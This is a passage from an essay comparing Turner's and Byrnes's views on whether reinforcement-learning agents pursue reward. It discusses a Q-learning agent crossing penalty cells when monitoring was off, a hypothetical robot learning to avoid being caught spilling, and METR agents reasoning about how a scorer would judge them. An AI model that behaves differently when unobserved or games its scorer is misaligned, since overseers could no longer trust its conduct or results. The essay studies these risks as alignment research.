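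One objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. He notes that evolution selected for leaving descendants without making that people's main aim. An early reply to the essay accepts that trained policies may not purely optimise anything, but points out that training is typically a search for policies that earn a lot of reward. The CoinRun results partly support both sides, because the agent learned the wrong goal but did much better once a few training levels distinguished it from the right one. That correction requires rewards in states where the goals differ, so it can't work where rewards are never given.

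Q-learning in small worlds is harder to describe as habit. Parisi and colleagues' agent chose the route with the highest estimated return, which crossed penalty cells with monitoring off because the software had recorded the unmonitored rewards as zero. Turner accepts that an algorithm can be guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions such as trying every action, which could destroy a real agent. His argument is therefore strongest for large worlds that an agent can't explore completely.

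Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might resemble the brain, argues that alignment still depends on designing the right reward function. He considers agents that plan with a learned model of the world, rate plans with a learned value function, and keep learning after deployment. Each new reward would pull the value function closer to the reward function. If this continues long enough, he expects the agent to find and exploit errors in the reward. If designers stop the updates early, the agent has to apply concepts such as "human flourishing" to situations for which it never learned them, a problem similar to de Blanc's.

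Byrnes agrees with Turner that an agent doesn't simply pursue whatever would be rewarding. People often avoid addictive drugs, for example, although taking them would produce a strong reward in the brain. In a state the agent has never visited, its learned values determine what it does, and the reward that follows may come too late to prevent damage.

The two accounts differ more clearly over a household robot whose owner penalises only the spills she sees. Turner's account implies that a robot that has learned to carry water carefully should tend to stay careful when she goes out. Byrnes expects that, with enough training, an agent will learn to avoid getting caught, because the data would be the same whether the penalty was for spilling or for being seen to spill. Recording a reward of 0 for unseen spills would speed up this learning by marking them as harmless. Skipping those updates would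 remove the false evidence, but nothing would correct the robot if it became careless while she was out.

Byrnes thinks a safe reward function would have to depend on what the agent is thinking as well as what it visibly does. He suggests that human compassion works this way: people learn it from others who are present, and it still produces reward or discomfort when they think of someone far away. Under this hypothesis, the brain in effect trains a reward model only where it has real evidence and keeps using it elsewhere. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a reward function that would make an AI safe.

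Neither account fully fits language models. They can reason about many unfamiliar moral questions much as people do, which suggests that an agent can fill some gaps sensibly without a specially designed reward. Byrnes attributes this ability to their imitation of human text, and expects that imitation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed what happens when a pretrained language model goes through reinforcement learning.

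The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to be cautious about extending Turner's argument to such models, since nearly all the agents in METR's sample thought about how a scorer would judge them. But many wanted to know about the scorer in order to pass their tasks, so their reasoning doesn't show whether they valued a high score for its own sake.
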